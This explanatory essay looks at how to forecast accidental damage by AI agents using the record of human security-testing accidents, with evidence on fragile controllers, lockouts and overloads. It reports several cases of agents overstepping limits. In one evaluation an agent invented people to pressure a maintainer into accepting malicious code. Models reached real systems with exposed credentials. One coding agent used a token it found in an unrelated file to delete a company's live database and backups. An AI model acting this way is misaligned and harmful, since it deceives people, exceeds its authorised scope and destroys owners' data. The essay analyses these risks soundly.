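# Accidental damage from security testing as a guide to forecasting damage by AI agents

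## Security tests, accidents and base rates

A security test is an authorised attempt to find weaknesses in a computer system before an attacker does. The system's owner runs the test or hires specialists to run it, then fixes the weaknesses they find. Testers use some of an attacker's methods on a working system, and occasionally they break it or mistakenly enter a machine that belongs to someone else.

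People have accidentally caused damage during security tests for decades. AI agents are language models that choose and carry out a long series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. They now have a documented record of accidents too, but a much shorter one. Anyone forecasting how often agents will do damage must decide how much to learn from the human record.

### From a scan to a research experiment

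*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) was written for US federal agencies, which by law must test their security at least once a year. Its main distinction is between examination and testing. Examination means reviewing configuration files, logs and firewall rules, and it seldom affects the system. Testing means sending something to the system and observing the response.

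A scan automatically probes many machines to learn what they run and which known flaws they have. The tool sends messages to each address. The replies show which machines are switched on, which programs are listening and often which versions, and the tool checks these details against a database of known flaws. A scan covers a whole company quickly, but an expert has to interpret the results because scanners report some flaws that do not exist. Scanners also rate each flaw separately, so they usually miss combinations of minor flaws that would let an attacker in.

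A penetration test is an authorised simulated attack in which testers look for that way in and show what an attacker could reach. Some testers start from the public internet, while others get an ordinary employee's account and see how far it takes them. The security company Rapid7 surveyed 206 of its own engagements between June 2019 and June 2020. About 52% were tests of a client's network from outside, 27% were tests from inside, 10% were attempts to trick the staff, and 2% were reviews of program code. Another 3% were red-team exercises, which combine trickery with attacks from outside and inside while the client's normal defences are running. Rapid7 compares an ordinary network test to a car inspection and a red-team exercise to a crash test.

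Research experiments are the most loosely defined group. A university team may scan a large part of the internet to count the machines with a certain flaw, or study how a self-copying program spreads. A laboratory may set an AI agent a hacking task to measure its abilities, with each attempt counted as one evaluation run. Usually there is no client, and the permission comes from the researchers' own institution, which can authorise tests only on its own machines. This makes it harder to determine the scope, which is the list of systems and actions that the owner has authorised.

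### Why testers work on live systems

Scarfone and colleagues warn that a system may halt unexpectedly whenever a tester or a tool interacts directly with it. They suggest working at night or at weekends, leaving out tests known to cause crashes, and testing duplicates of the systems in daily use.

Testing on duplicate systems would remove most of the danger if the duplicates were faithful, but a copy rarely includes the forgotten server or reused password that an attacker looks for. Some equipment also costs too much to duplicate, and a test of how staff react needs the actual staff. In a covert test, senior managers give permission but the IT department is not told. Scarfone and colleagues think this is a better guide to everyday security, since nobody is on the alert, but riskier than an open test, in which the IT staff can help to limit the effects.

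Evaluators of AI agents face the same choice between realism and safety. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built simulated networks for an evaluation in July 2026 but left the agents connected to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that a capable human attacker would have had internet access.

### What AI agents already do

AI agents also do some of the ordinary testing. CREST, an accreditation body for security testers, found that 81% of firms offering threat-led penetration tests (attacks modelled on real adversaries) use AI beyond experimentation but limit its autonomy, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*. The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026) describes a survey of 500 leaders by the vendor Intruder, in which 55% reported using AI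 penetration testing and were more worried about data privacy and the safety of live systems than about quality. Security teams in general seem slower to adopt AI. The intelligence firm Flashpoint found that only 25% had actively deployed it, according to Palmer (2026) in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*. The best models can do a great deal on their own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) records how two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had switched off the safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start. Models have been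 less successful against real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra's success rate in challenges on real software and hardware was 63% on the easy ones, 39% on the hard ones and zero on the hardest, graded "elite". Agents also tend to lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between the stages of a test, according to a review of 111 studies that Markovic (2026) summarised in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, though most of those studies probably concern older models.

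### Out-of-scope action, intrusion and damage

Accidental damage here means an outage, loss of data, physical harm or cost that a test caused and nobody intended. An outage is not accidental if the owner asked the tester to take the server down to prove that it could be done.

Reports about AI agents often do not distinguish damage from out-of-scope actions and intrusions. An out-of-scope action is one taken on a system or person outside the authorised scope, whether or not it succeeds or does harm. An intrusion is access gained to a real system without its owner's permission.

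AISI's evaluation of July 2026 identified 19 out-of-scope actions by AI agents but found no resulting real-world harm. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Its security team then noticed odd data transfers leaving the research systems, and investigators reviewed every run. They found the 19 actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the other most serious attempts also failed.

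*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Whether any of these intrusions caused damage is a separate question.

Damage can also happen when a tester stays within the agreed limits. For example, a tester may scan a machine that is on the agreed list, in the agreed way, and the machine may stop working because it is old. Scarfone and colleagues warn of this risk.

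The accident rate depends on which outcomes count as accidents. If every run with an out-of-scope action counts, AISI's evaluation had a rate of 10 in 122, about 8%. If only damage counts, the rate was 0 in 122, provided that damage excludes the staff time AISI and GitHub, which hosted the project, spent removing what the agent had left behind. Records of human testing probably capture damage more fully than harmless out-of-scope actions, because people notice a crashed server, while a tester who briefly strays onto the wrong address may never find out. A forecaster who compares outages caused by human testers with out-of-scope actions by agents is therefore comparing different outcomes.

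### Forecasting from a reference class

To estimate the risk of a planned security test, a forecaster can study the plan, including who will test what and with which tools, or check how often similar tests have gone wrong. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called these the internal and external approaches, which are now better known as the inside and outside views. They thought that neglect of past cases was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

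Daniel Kahneman's own example is a school textbook that he and a team were writing in the 1970s. After a year of work, Kahneman asked everyone to estimate privately how much longer it would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The expert had known this when writing down an estimate in line with everyone else's. The book took eight years. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view here a fluke; the argument for the outside view is only that it gets the forecaster into the right range.

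Inside-view estimates of risk tend to be too low because a plan can fail in many ways, each unlikely. Suppose a penetration test could go wrong in twenty independent ways, each with a 1% chance. A tester could reasonably dismiss each one, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

A forecaster taking the outside view starts from a base rate, which is drawn from a set of past cases called the reference class. The base rate is the number of accidents divided by the exposure, the number of occasions on which an accident could have happened: tests, devices scanned or evaluation runs. Exposure is usually harder to find than the number of accidents, because only accidents make news. Personal experience is a poor substitute for this data. Rapid7 estimates that the busiest penetration tester does fewer than 25 tests a year, or fewer than 250 in ten years. If one test in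 500 did damage, about six in ten testers who had each done 250 tests would never have caused any, and might honestly say that it does not happen.

Kahneman and Tversky set out a procedure in five steps:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Estimate how outcomes are distributed in it, including the average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand.
4. Judge how well such intuitions predict outcomes.
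5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, and move it further the worse the intuitions predict.

For a single rate the last step comes down to a short formula. If b is the base rate, s the estimate from the specifics of the case, and c the predictability on a scale from 0 to 1, then

forecast = b + c × (s − b).

If c is 0, the forecast is the base rate regardless of the specifics of the case, and if c is 1, it is the forecaster's unadjusted impression. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion for better practice and noted that nobody had tested it systematically.

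### One test, several base rates

The first step is the difficult one because every event belongs to many classes. Suppose an AI agent is going to run a penetration test on a hospital's network, and a forecaster has the records below. The numbers are invented. The last column gives the range of true rates that are plausible given each count, using a standard 95% interval.

| Reference class | Tests | Tests with an outage | Base rate | Plausible range |
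|---|---|---|---|---|
| All penetration tests | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Tests on hospitals | 50 | 2 | 4% | 0.5% to 14% |
| Tests on hospitals by AI agents | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 60% |

All three rates are correct, and they range from zero to one in twenty-five. The rate for all tests is precise, but it comes mostly from tests of banks and web shops. The tests in the bottom row are most like the coming one, but there are only four. Seeing no outages in four tests would be unsurprising whether the true rate was 1% or 10%, so the row is almost no help in estimating the risk. Kahneman and Tversky saw the same difficulty in forecasting a novel's sales. There are many other novels to compare it with, but they vary widely. The author's earlier books are the natural comparison, but there may be few of them, and they may all be unlike the new one.

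Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as a long-run frequency, advised taking the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In the table that is probably the hospitals, though deciding that 50 tests are enough and four are not takes judgment. The advice also doesn't settle which class to use when classes overlap and neither is narrower. This would happen if the table had a fourth record, of 200 tests by AI agents on networks of every kind, because the coming test would belong to both that class and the hospital class. Alan Hájek has argued that the problem remains in another form even if we treat probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency, because a person's probability still depends on which facts about the case they take into account.

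So the forecaster has to choose a base rate, and can then adjust it. Suppose the forecaster starts from the hospitals' 4%. The plan for this test looks bad, with old equipment on the network and nobody watching the agent overnight, and from those details alone the forecaster would guess 12%. If such guesses deserve a predictability of 0.25, the forecast is 4 + 0.25 × (12 − 4), or 6%. Starting from the 1% for all tests, with the same guess and predictability, gives 3.75%. The choice of class therefore changes the forecast by 2.25 percentage points, slightly more than the 2 points that the details of the plan added to the hospitals' rate.

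The classes are less tidy for real agents than in the table. The human record is long and covers live systems of every sort, but it contains only accidents caused by people or by tools that people started. The agents' own record is much more relevant, but it is small and recent, and some of it comes from evaluations with the safeguards switched off. A forecaster has to choose which accident rate to start from and how far to adjust it. Those choices depend partly on a transfer weight, a number from 0 to 1 for how much one past human test counts as evidence about an agent's test. Setting that number sensibly requires knowing what caused the human accidents and whether an agent in the tester's place would have caused them too.

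## How a scan crashes equipment

Some machines break during an ordinary scan within the agreed scope, because they cannot cope with the messages they receive.

### From probe to failure

A full scan has three stages, and a fragile device can fail at any of them. The scanner usually begins with a ping sweep, in which it sends a short message to every address in a range and records which ones reply. A single ping contains no command and is about the lightest traffic a scanner produces, but large pings in quick succession can disrupt a fragile device. In a mailing-list discussion among engineers, Mark Rivers described controllers that lost their network connection under such a stream and never regained it (quoted in Purves, 2006).

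The scanner then tries to connect to each machine's ports, the numbered channels on which programs listen. Each connection uses memory and processor time on that machine. An office computer can hold thousands of connections at once, but a small device may have room for only a few. *Industrial Control Systems (ICS) Security* (Johnson and Taylor, 2016) describes a laboratory test of a solar inverter, which converts the current from solar panels for the grid. Connecting to all its open ports crashed the system.

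In the third stage the scanner checks for known flaws by sending messages to the listening programs and examining the replies. Some of these messages are deliberately odd. Tilaro and Copy explain why this causes trouble in *Assessment and Testing of Industrial Devices Robustness Against Cyber Security Attacks*. The rules for a network protocol are usually written in ordinary language and cannot cover every faulty message, so each programmer decides how to handle the rest. The number of faulty messages grows exponentially with the number of fields in a message. If a message has ten fields, each either valid or wrong in one of three ways, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Only one of them is entirely valid, and a manufacturer will have tested very few of the others.

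A device that mishandles a message may hang until someone cuts and restores its power. It may restart by itself, or it may keep running with its network connection dead, so that operators can no longer see or control it. A scan can also do harm without crashing the device. Tilaro and Copy watched for excessive memory use, overloaded processors and delays in a controller's signals to physical equipment. A scanner would probably miss all of these, since it generally detects only whether the device still replies.

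### Why operational technology is more fragile

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The typical example is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors, runs a short program and sets motors or valves, many times a second. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a guide from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, gives reasons why such equipment copes badly with scans. It stays in service much longer than office computers, so its processors are typically generations out of date. It often sits on slow, old networks that a scan can overwhelm. And because it does only one job, sloppy programming can go unnoticed for years, until a scanner sends something that no other machine on the network has sent.

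Owners also find it hard to repair these weaknesses. A heating or cooling system may have to run continuously, and the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Industrial Control System Security within NASA's Critical and Supporting Infrastructure* (2017) points out that the software may outlive the manufacturer's support for it. Manufacturers had little reason to change. Stefan Lüders, who tested the security of controllers at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, showed them the results. *(No) Security in Automation!?* (Lüders, 2008) reports their answer: "There is no market demand for having security in PLCs!"

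Major brands of controller also had faults of this kind. Tofino Security's *On Shaky Ground* describes about 4,000 tests of whether two of these brands followed their protocol correctly. The tests found more than 60 errors. Most were just wrong error messages, but several malformed messages made a device respond or communicate in inappropriate ways. Tofino sells protection for such controllers, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

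### CERN's bench tests

CERN uses the same kinds of controller as industry. In 2005 its team set up a test bench and tried 31 devices, mostly PLCs, from seven manufacturers. The team tested some devices with more than one firmware version, which brought the total to 53 tests.

The team ran two trials. One was a full scan with Nessus, a widely used vulnerability scanner that made about 10,000 checks. The other used the program Netwox to mount a denial-of-service attack, which tries to overwhelm a device with traffic. The percentages below are from Lüders, and the counts are calculated from them, assuming that all 53 tests included both trials.

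| Trial | Result | Share | Implied count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Passed, with only minor security problems | 68% | 36 |
| Vulnerability scan | Failed: the scan found serious security holes | 15% | 8 |
| Vulnerability scan | Crashed during the scan | 17% | 9 |
| Denial-of-service attack | Still answered a ping afterwards | 75% | 40 |
| Denial-of-service attack | Stopped answering until someone cut and restored the power | 25% | 13 |

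Only the crashes in the scan resemble the accidents at issue here. In the 15% of tests that "failed", the scanner found security holes such as unprotected file access. The 25% figure comes from a deliberate attack, which no careful tester would launch at a working factory. It is evidence of how little traffic some controllers could handle, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how often scans break them.

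The 17% could be too low for equipment in use. According to Lüders's slides for *Control-System Cyber-Security (CS)2* (2007), all the devices were fully configured but idle. The team also tested a set of PLCs while they were continuously exchanging data, as they would in a plant, and found that they were much more likely to lose communication, though Lüders does not say how much more.

The overall crash rate may also be too high. Results often improved when the team installed newer firmware, so tests of older versions raised the rate. This matters less because many plants also run old firmware, since owners cannot always update a controller in production. A full scan is also much heavier than a ping sweep or a check for one flaw.

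The 53 tests are also not fully independent. Two firmware versions of one PLC share most of their code, and a manufacturer may use the same network software across a product line. One bug could therefore account for several of the nine crashes.

CERN's totals changed as the work went on. Control Global's *CERN seeking secure COTS controls, networking for collider* (2006) gives an earlier count of 25 devices, of which 57% passed the scan and 68% passed the Netwox attack. The slides from the time give a total of 31, while CERN's much later article *Internet of Damn Insecure Stupid Things* uses a looser figure, "hundreds of devices", for those in which the 2005 tests revealed basic weaknesses.

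### Accidents outside the laboratory

The best-known field cases come from Duggan's guide. During a ping sweep of a live network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, an arm whose controller had been on standby swung 180 degrees. The person in the room was out of its reach. In the other case, someone ran a ping sweep to inventory the machines on a chip factory's network. A system controlling production hung, and $50,000 worth of silicon wafers were destroyed. That sweep was not strictly a security test, but a tester would have begun with the same step.

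Both stories are alarming because a ping sweep is so mild, but they are weak evidence. Duggan gives no date, place or company for either, and includes them as warnings at the start of a guide. They don't show how often sweeps caused such accidents. For the arm, the only published evidence that the sweep was to blame is the timing.

NASA's case has a better source, an audit by an inspector general with access to the agency's staff and records. A vulnerability scan made equipment fail, and NASA lost contact with an Earth science spacecraft while it was passing overhead. Controllers could not collect data until the next orbital pass. The audit also describes a fire in a large engineering oven that destroyed spacecraft hardware. A security patch caused the fire by rebooting a computer that monitored the oven, so it should not be counted as a testing accident.

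The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar failures in weapons. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed security assessments of weapon systems tested between 2012 and 2017, most of them still under development. An ordinary scan was enough to disable parts of some weapons, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons after a scan. GAO withheld the names of the systems and did not give the number of cases, so these accidents cannot be used to estimate a rate either.

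GAO's audit also suggests two reasons the accident record could understate the danger. First, some weapon systems had never had a security test because officials feared it would disrupt operations. If other owners are equally cautious, the most fragile equipment has contributed few accidents because it has rarely been scanned. Second, operators who are used to unexplained crashes are unlikely to report one caused by a scan as an accident. When one test team deliberately rebooted a weapon system, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. Some crashes may also be wrongly blamed on scans, since a device that crashes often will sometimes do so during a scan by coincidence.

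### The Heartbleed scans

Ordinary data centres also contain fragile devices. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that could expose passwords and keys, and security teams hurried to scan for it. Many HP servers contained a management card called Integrated Lights-Out 2 (iLO 2), a small separate computer that lets staff control the server remotely. On 24 April HP (2014) warned customers that these cards, which did not have the flaw, stopped working when scanned for it.

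First-generation cards also locked up, and the remedy was to physically remove the power, according to the title of a separate HP notice reproduced in Secualive's vulnerability listing (2014). That usually means visiting the server and interrupting whatever it is doing. The official US record, the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2014-2601*, lists the fault as a flaw in the card's software, which malicious traffic could also trigger.

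HP did not publish the number of cards that failed, and the number would be a poor guide to how often scans do damage. Every card with the same firmware could fail under the same check, so a company with 500 of them might have had 500 failures in an afternoon. A forecaster who entered these as 500 separate accidents would be overcounting, because one bug caused them all.

### The usual precautions and their gaps

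Testers can slow a scan down and, as Scarfone and colleagues advise, leave out checks known to cause crashes. Leaving out checks helps only with those that have already crashed something. People began running the Heartbleed check across whole companies when it was only days old, and they had no reason to leave it out until the cards failed.

Owners often respond by giving testers an exclusion list of machines not to scan. Rapid7's *A Deep Dive into Reversing CODESYS* (2023) opens with a manager stopping a tester from scanning the factory floor because the devices "fall over" and halt production. The scene is a typical one rather than a record of a particular accident, but testers evidently still recognise it. An exclusion list drawn from an owner's inventory misses any machine the inventory omits. NASA's security database recorded 32 of its 397 systems as containing operational technology,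 and three NASA centres had listed none. When the inspectors visited two of those centres, they found nearly 100 control systems. An exclusion list based on the database would have left these open to scanning.

Passive listening avoids crashing fragile devices by sending them nothing. A tool copies the traffic already on the network and uses it to identify devices. It misses devices that stay silent while it is listening and flaws that only show up in response to a probe. *Safer and Optimised Vulnerability Scanning for Operational Technology* proposes listening first, then using the results to choose a smaller set of active checks.

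Duggan recommends avoiding active probes of working control systems altogether. Testers can instead find the machines by reading the configuration of the network's switches and routers, or by following the cables. They can list the open ports from the machine itself and look up its software version in a database of known flaws. Operators should know about the test and be ready to take manual control. These methods are slower. They also require the owner's cooperation, so they are of little use in a penetration test meant to show what an outsider could do.

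In the 2009 paper *Securing Control Systems Against Cyber Attacks*, Lüders advises buyers to scan devices before they go into service, and to replace any that fail or put them behind extra protection. Such a scan would have caught the devices that crashed in CERN's bench tests, but not a device that fails only under load. No test before 2014 could have included the Heartbleed check.

### Have devices become sturdier?

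Some manufacturers have improved. By 2015 CERN had spent several years testing controllers with Siemens and reporting faults to manufacturers. Its slide deck *Open-source fuzzing testing for critical equipment robustness* (2015) credits some vendors with decent practices. But according to the same slides, many vulnerable devices were still in use and old faults kept returning in new versions.

Later evidence is patchy. Suchorab and colleagues sent large numbers of malformed messages to several models of Siemens PLC and found several flaws, including a previously unknown one in the modern S7-1500. CERN's *20 years of securing controls (or trying to)*, an abridged version of a 2025 conference paper, describes recent tests of custom-made circuit boards for fast feedback control. The boards broke down completely when they received malformed messages, and staff had to reload the firmware on some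 of them to get them working again.

CERN concludes that little has changed in twenty years. However, most of its recent examples involve exposed passwords and missing access controls, which make a device easy to break into but not necessarily easy to crash. The circuit boards are a better example, but CERN designed them for a special purpose, and they may be less robust than a commercial PLC. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2005 trial on a comparable range of current products, so there is no modern figure to compare with the 17%. A forecaster has to allow for a crash rate well below 17% on new equipment and perhaps not much below it on old equipment still in service.

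### An agent that chooses its own probes

A conventional scanner works through a fixed list of checks, whereas an AI agent can decide what to send after each reply, which could make it safer. If the first reply shows that a machine is a factory controller, the agent can look up the model and read its manual, then either leave the machine alone or send two careful queries instead of the thousands a scanner would send. An agent with an account on the owner's systems could use Duggan's gentler methods without sending the controller anything.

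Sending fewer messages does not guarantee a lower risk, because each message may be more dangerous. Small risks add up over many messages. Suppose a scanner sends 10,000 messages, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash. An agent sends only 50, but they are more unusual, and each has an independent 1 in 500 chance. With these invented numbers, the chance of at least one crash is about 9.5% in both cases.

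Each message an agent sends may be riskier than a scanner's, at least when the agent is hunting for new flaws. Tilaro and Copy found random input comparatively ineffective at uncovering faults, because even a simple program rejects most of it at once. Tests designed with knowledge of the protocol get further into the software, where the serious bugs are, and capable agents have a lot of that knowledge. Hartman (2006), an accelerator engineer, wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Re: Ioc denial of service attacks* that a typical scan should not crash the controllers in question, but that one specially crafted scan reliably cut older ones off the network until someone rebooted them.

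A well-meaning tester can also crash equipment. Rapid7's *How I Shut Down a Test Factory with a Single Layer 2 Packet* (2019) describes how a researcher who was trying to find devices on an industrial network stopped the factory with one message. The protocol the researcher used both discovers and configures devices. The mistake did little harm because it was a test factory, but an agent that knew the protocol equally well could make the same mistake in a real one.

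Another advantage of a fixed scanner is that its accidents are repeatable. Once the Heartbleed check had disabled some cards, HP could warn everyone else, and scanner makers could change the check. An agent may write a new probe for each device, which makes one crash less useful for preventing the next. But varied probes are less likely to disable 500 identical machines at once, unless many copies of the same AI model produce the same probe.

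No published trial appears to have compared agents with conventional scanners on fragile equipment, so it is uncertain which would cause more crashes. The answer also depends on what the agent does. Agents can run ordinary scanners as tools, and a controller that crashes under a Nessus scan will crash no matter who started the scan. In that case, the human record of scan failures should get a transfer weight close to 1, provided the equipment and settings are similar. When an agent writes its own probes, the weight should be much lower, and a forecaster cannot tell from the human record whether to move the estimate up or down.

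## How testers and agents disrupt live services

A well-built server will usually survive a scan that would crash a factory controller, but a test can still interrupt the server's work. An exploit may crash the program under attack, repeated logins may lock people out of their accounts, or traffic may overload the service. Someone with valid access may change or delete real data. The first three problems usually last minutes or hours, but lost data can take days to restore, and some of it may be unrecoverable.

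Owners seldom publish details of such accidents, so much of the evidence comes from people in the trade. In *Collection of problems in production systems while pen-testing* (2008), Adriano Leite, writing from the logistics company DHL, asked a mailing list of penetration testers what they had broken on live production systems. Leite began with problems seen when outside firms tested the systems that Leite and colleagues worked on. The post is therefore a rare account from the owner's side, though it gives no dates or costs.

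### Exploits that crash the program

An exploit is input that takes advantage of a flaw, often to run the attacker's own commands. Many exploits overwrite part of a program's memory and depend on the exact layout of that memory. If the target runs a slightly different version than the exploit was written for, the program may treat meaningless data as instructions and crash. Testers can reduce this risk by checking the version first, but they can't always tell from outside which version is running.

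The damage from a crash depends on what crashes. When one of several identical web servers stops, the others take over its work and users may notice nothing. A crash in the core of the operating system takes down the whole machine. A restart normally fixes either problem within minutes, as long as someone notices and the program was not in the middle of writing data. NHS Digital's *Data Security Standard 9*, guidance for England's health service, warns that a test may make a service unavailable until someone reboots it, and that the risk depends on how aggressive the test is and how old the equipment is.

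Even a port scan can disrupt a live service. Leite reported that scans had hung services on production servers, with known problems on AS/400, HP-UX and Solaris, which large companies used for important work.

Some outages last much longer than a restart takes. Rapid7's *Being Fearless in Pentesting* describes a client who said at a pre-test meeting that the previous consultancy had taken down the client's critical infrastructure for more than eight hours and interrupted services in neighbouring areas. Rapid7 does not name the client or explain what the consultancy did, so the cause may have been a scan of fragile equipment rather than an exploit. The account is secondhand and comes from a company that sells tests, but neither the client nor Rapid7 had an obvious reason to invent it.

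AI agents could make this kind of accident worse by retrying. Many servers restart a crashed program automatically, so a single failed exploit might interrupt the service for 30 seconds. If an agent tries again every minute and crashes the program each time, the service is down half the time. Some servers stop restarting a program that keeps crashing, which then stays down until a person intervenes. A human tester can make the same mistake, but is more likely to stop because they get bored or someone calls to complain.

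### Logins that lock people out

Many organisations lock an account after several wrong passwords, to stop attackers from guessing. Testers who guess passwords trigger the same rule. Suppose the limit is five wrong passwords in half an hour. A tool that quickly tries ten common passwords on each of 2,000 accounts will lock nearly all of them. A careful tester finds out the limit first and stays well below it, but can still lock out an employee who has just mistyped a password four times.

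Many systems unlock an account automatically after a set time, and an administrator can usually unlock it sooner. The limit on guesses therefore matters less than which accounts the tester includes. Programs also use accounts to log in to one another. If one of these locks, a payroll run or a website may stop working, and staff may take hours to trace the fault to a password test.

A badly written response to failed logins can do more lasting harm. Java Backend Technology's *What Caused the Massive P1 Outage?* recounts a developer's story about a security scanner that checked for weak passwords. The scanner's repeated login attempts triggered a bug that reset every user's password. Such a reset does not expire on its own, so staff must restore the old passwords from a backup or every user must choose a new one. The story was reposted on a blog, so it is weak evidence, but the mechanism is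 plausible. The damage would also be hard to foresee, because the tester would have had to know about a bug that the owner had not found.

Agents add a coordination problem. If three copies of an agent work on the same network and each may try two passwords per account, together they can make six attempts on an account and exceed a limit of five, even though each copy followed its instructions. The testers need one shared count of attempts for the whole test.

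### Traffic that overloads a service

A service slows down well before traffic reaches its capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and the service can handle an average of μ per second. The average time from a request's arrival to its answer is then

T = 1 / (μ − λ).

Suppose a website can handle 100 requests a second and its customers send 80. The average response takes 1/20 of a second. If a test adds 15 requests a second, the average response takes 1/5 of a second, or four times as long. With 19 extra requests a second it takes a full second, and with 20 or more the queue grows without limit. Adding 15 requests a second at night, when customers send only 40, would hardly slow the site. This is one reason for the common advice to test outside business hours.

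Testers can easily stop their traffic, but a backlog may remain. Suppose a website can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. If a test pushes the total to 110 for ten minutes, 6,000 requests pile up. Once the test stops, the website can clear 20 of them a second, so it needs another five minutes to catch up. Real services can take much longer. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also runs the Wikidata Query Service, a tool for searching a large database of facts. In May 2026 its engineers limited traffic from a group of scrapers, programs that copy data from websites. Wikimedia Phabricator's work ticket *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) records that fewer queries timed out afterwards, but one data centre kept falling further behind on updates. A second data centre was unaffected, and the next morning the engineers took the lagging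 servers out of use.

A security test can disrupt a part of the system that isn't being tested. Leite described automated scans of web pages with forms that send email. A scanner looking for injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a form, submits the form repeatedly with odd input. Each submission sends an email, so the scan can clog an important business mailbox or crash the server that forwards the mail, even if the website keeps working. Someone then has to separate the junk from customers' real messages, which takes longer than restarting a server.

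Another of Leite's examples was a false alarm. An outside tester reported that an e-commerce website could not handle more than 100 simultaneous connections. Developers, network architects and security specialists wasted time investigating before they found that the tester's own Windows XP computer could not handle more than ten. A forecaster counting outages from testers' reports could easily have included this false alarm.

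Better-documented cases of accidental overload come from outside security testing. Officials told an Australian Senate committee that a web crawler called YisouSpider had overloaded the parliament's website for several hours on 23 January 2026, according to iTnews' *Errant security certificate behind six-hour Senate web service outage*. Crawlers visit pages to index them for search engines. The case shows that such ordinary automated requests can unintentionally take a website down, and that hours can pass before staff stop them.

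Owners can reduce the damage by capping the rate of requests from each source or by adding capacity. GovCMS, the Australian government's shared web platform, uses a content delivery network, which answers many requests from stored copies of pages, and automatic scaling, which adds servers when demand rises. It still requires notice and approval before a penetration test, partly to avoid disruption. Stored copies help little against a scanner that sends a different request each time, because the main server has to answer each one.

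AI agents have already caused one overload and may have contributed to another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that sustained high-volume activity by agents made an internal server that supplies software packages unavailable on 4 July 2026, and that staff had rebuilt it by 8 July. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Wikimedia's finding that OpenAI agents had crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May.

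### Valid access to real data

Data can also be lost when every program is working correctly. Someone logs in with a valid password or key and runs a command that destroys data, usually because they misjudge what it will affect. The account's permissions determine how much damage the command can do. Penetration testers face this risk when they succeed, because a successful test often gives them control of an administrator's account.

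The two agent accidents below happened during software work, not security testing, so neither belongs in a count of testing accidents.

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had an AI agent working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the live system for trying out changes. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) gives Crane's account. The agent came across a credential that did not match and decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

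Crane wrote that the token had "blanket authority" over Railway's interface, including the power to delete volumes. Nothing restricted the command to the staging environment, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. In nine seconds, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with the volume.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also said it had broken a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. As the agent quoted it, that rule concerned commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, so it did not strictly cover deleting a storage volume. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, which by its own account it had broken. A language model's account of its own earlier behaviour is a reconstruction and may be wrong,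 but this one fits the recorded actions.

PocketOS had no access to its reservation system for more than 30 hours. It had a three-month-old backup elsewhere, which took more than three days to restore, according to IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026). The company was working again by early May, with significant gaps in its data.

Amazon's case is less clear. In December 2025 an outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) summarises a later Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused it. The outage lasted 13 hours, affected parts of mainland China, and began when Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions,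 which were wider than expected because of a human error. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never published its internal report, so the newspaper relied on four unnamed people.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI, because a role (a set of permissions) had been misconfigured. It argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption was brief, affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also called a report of a second AWS incident "entirely false". According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

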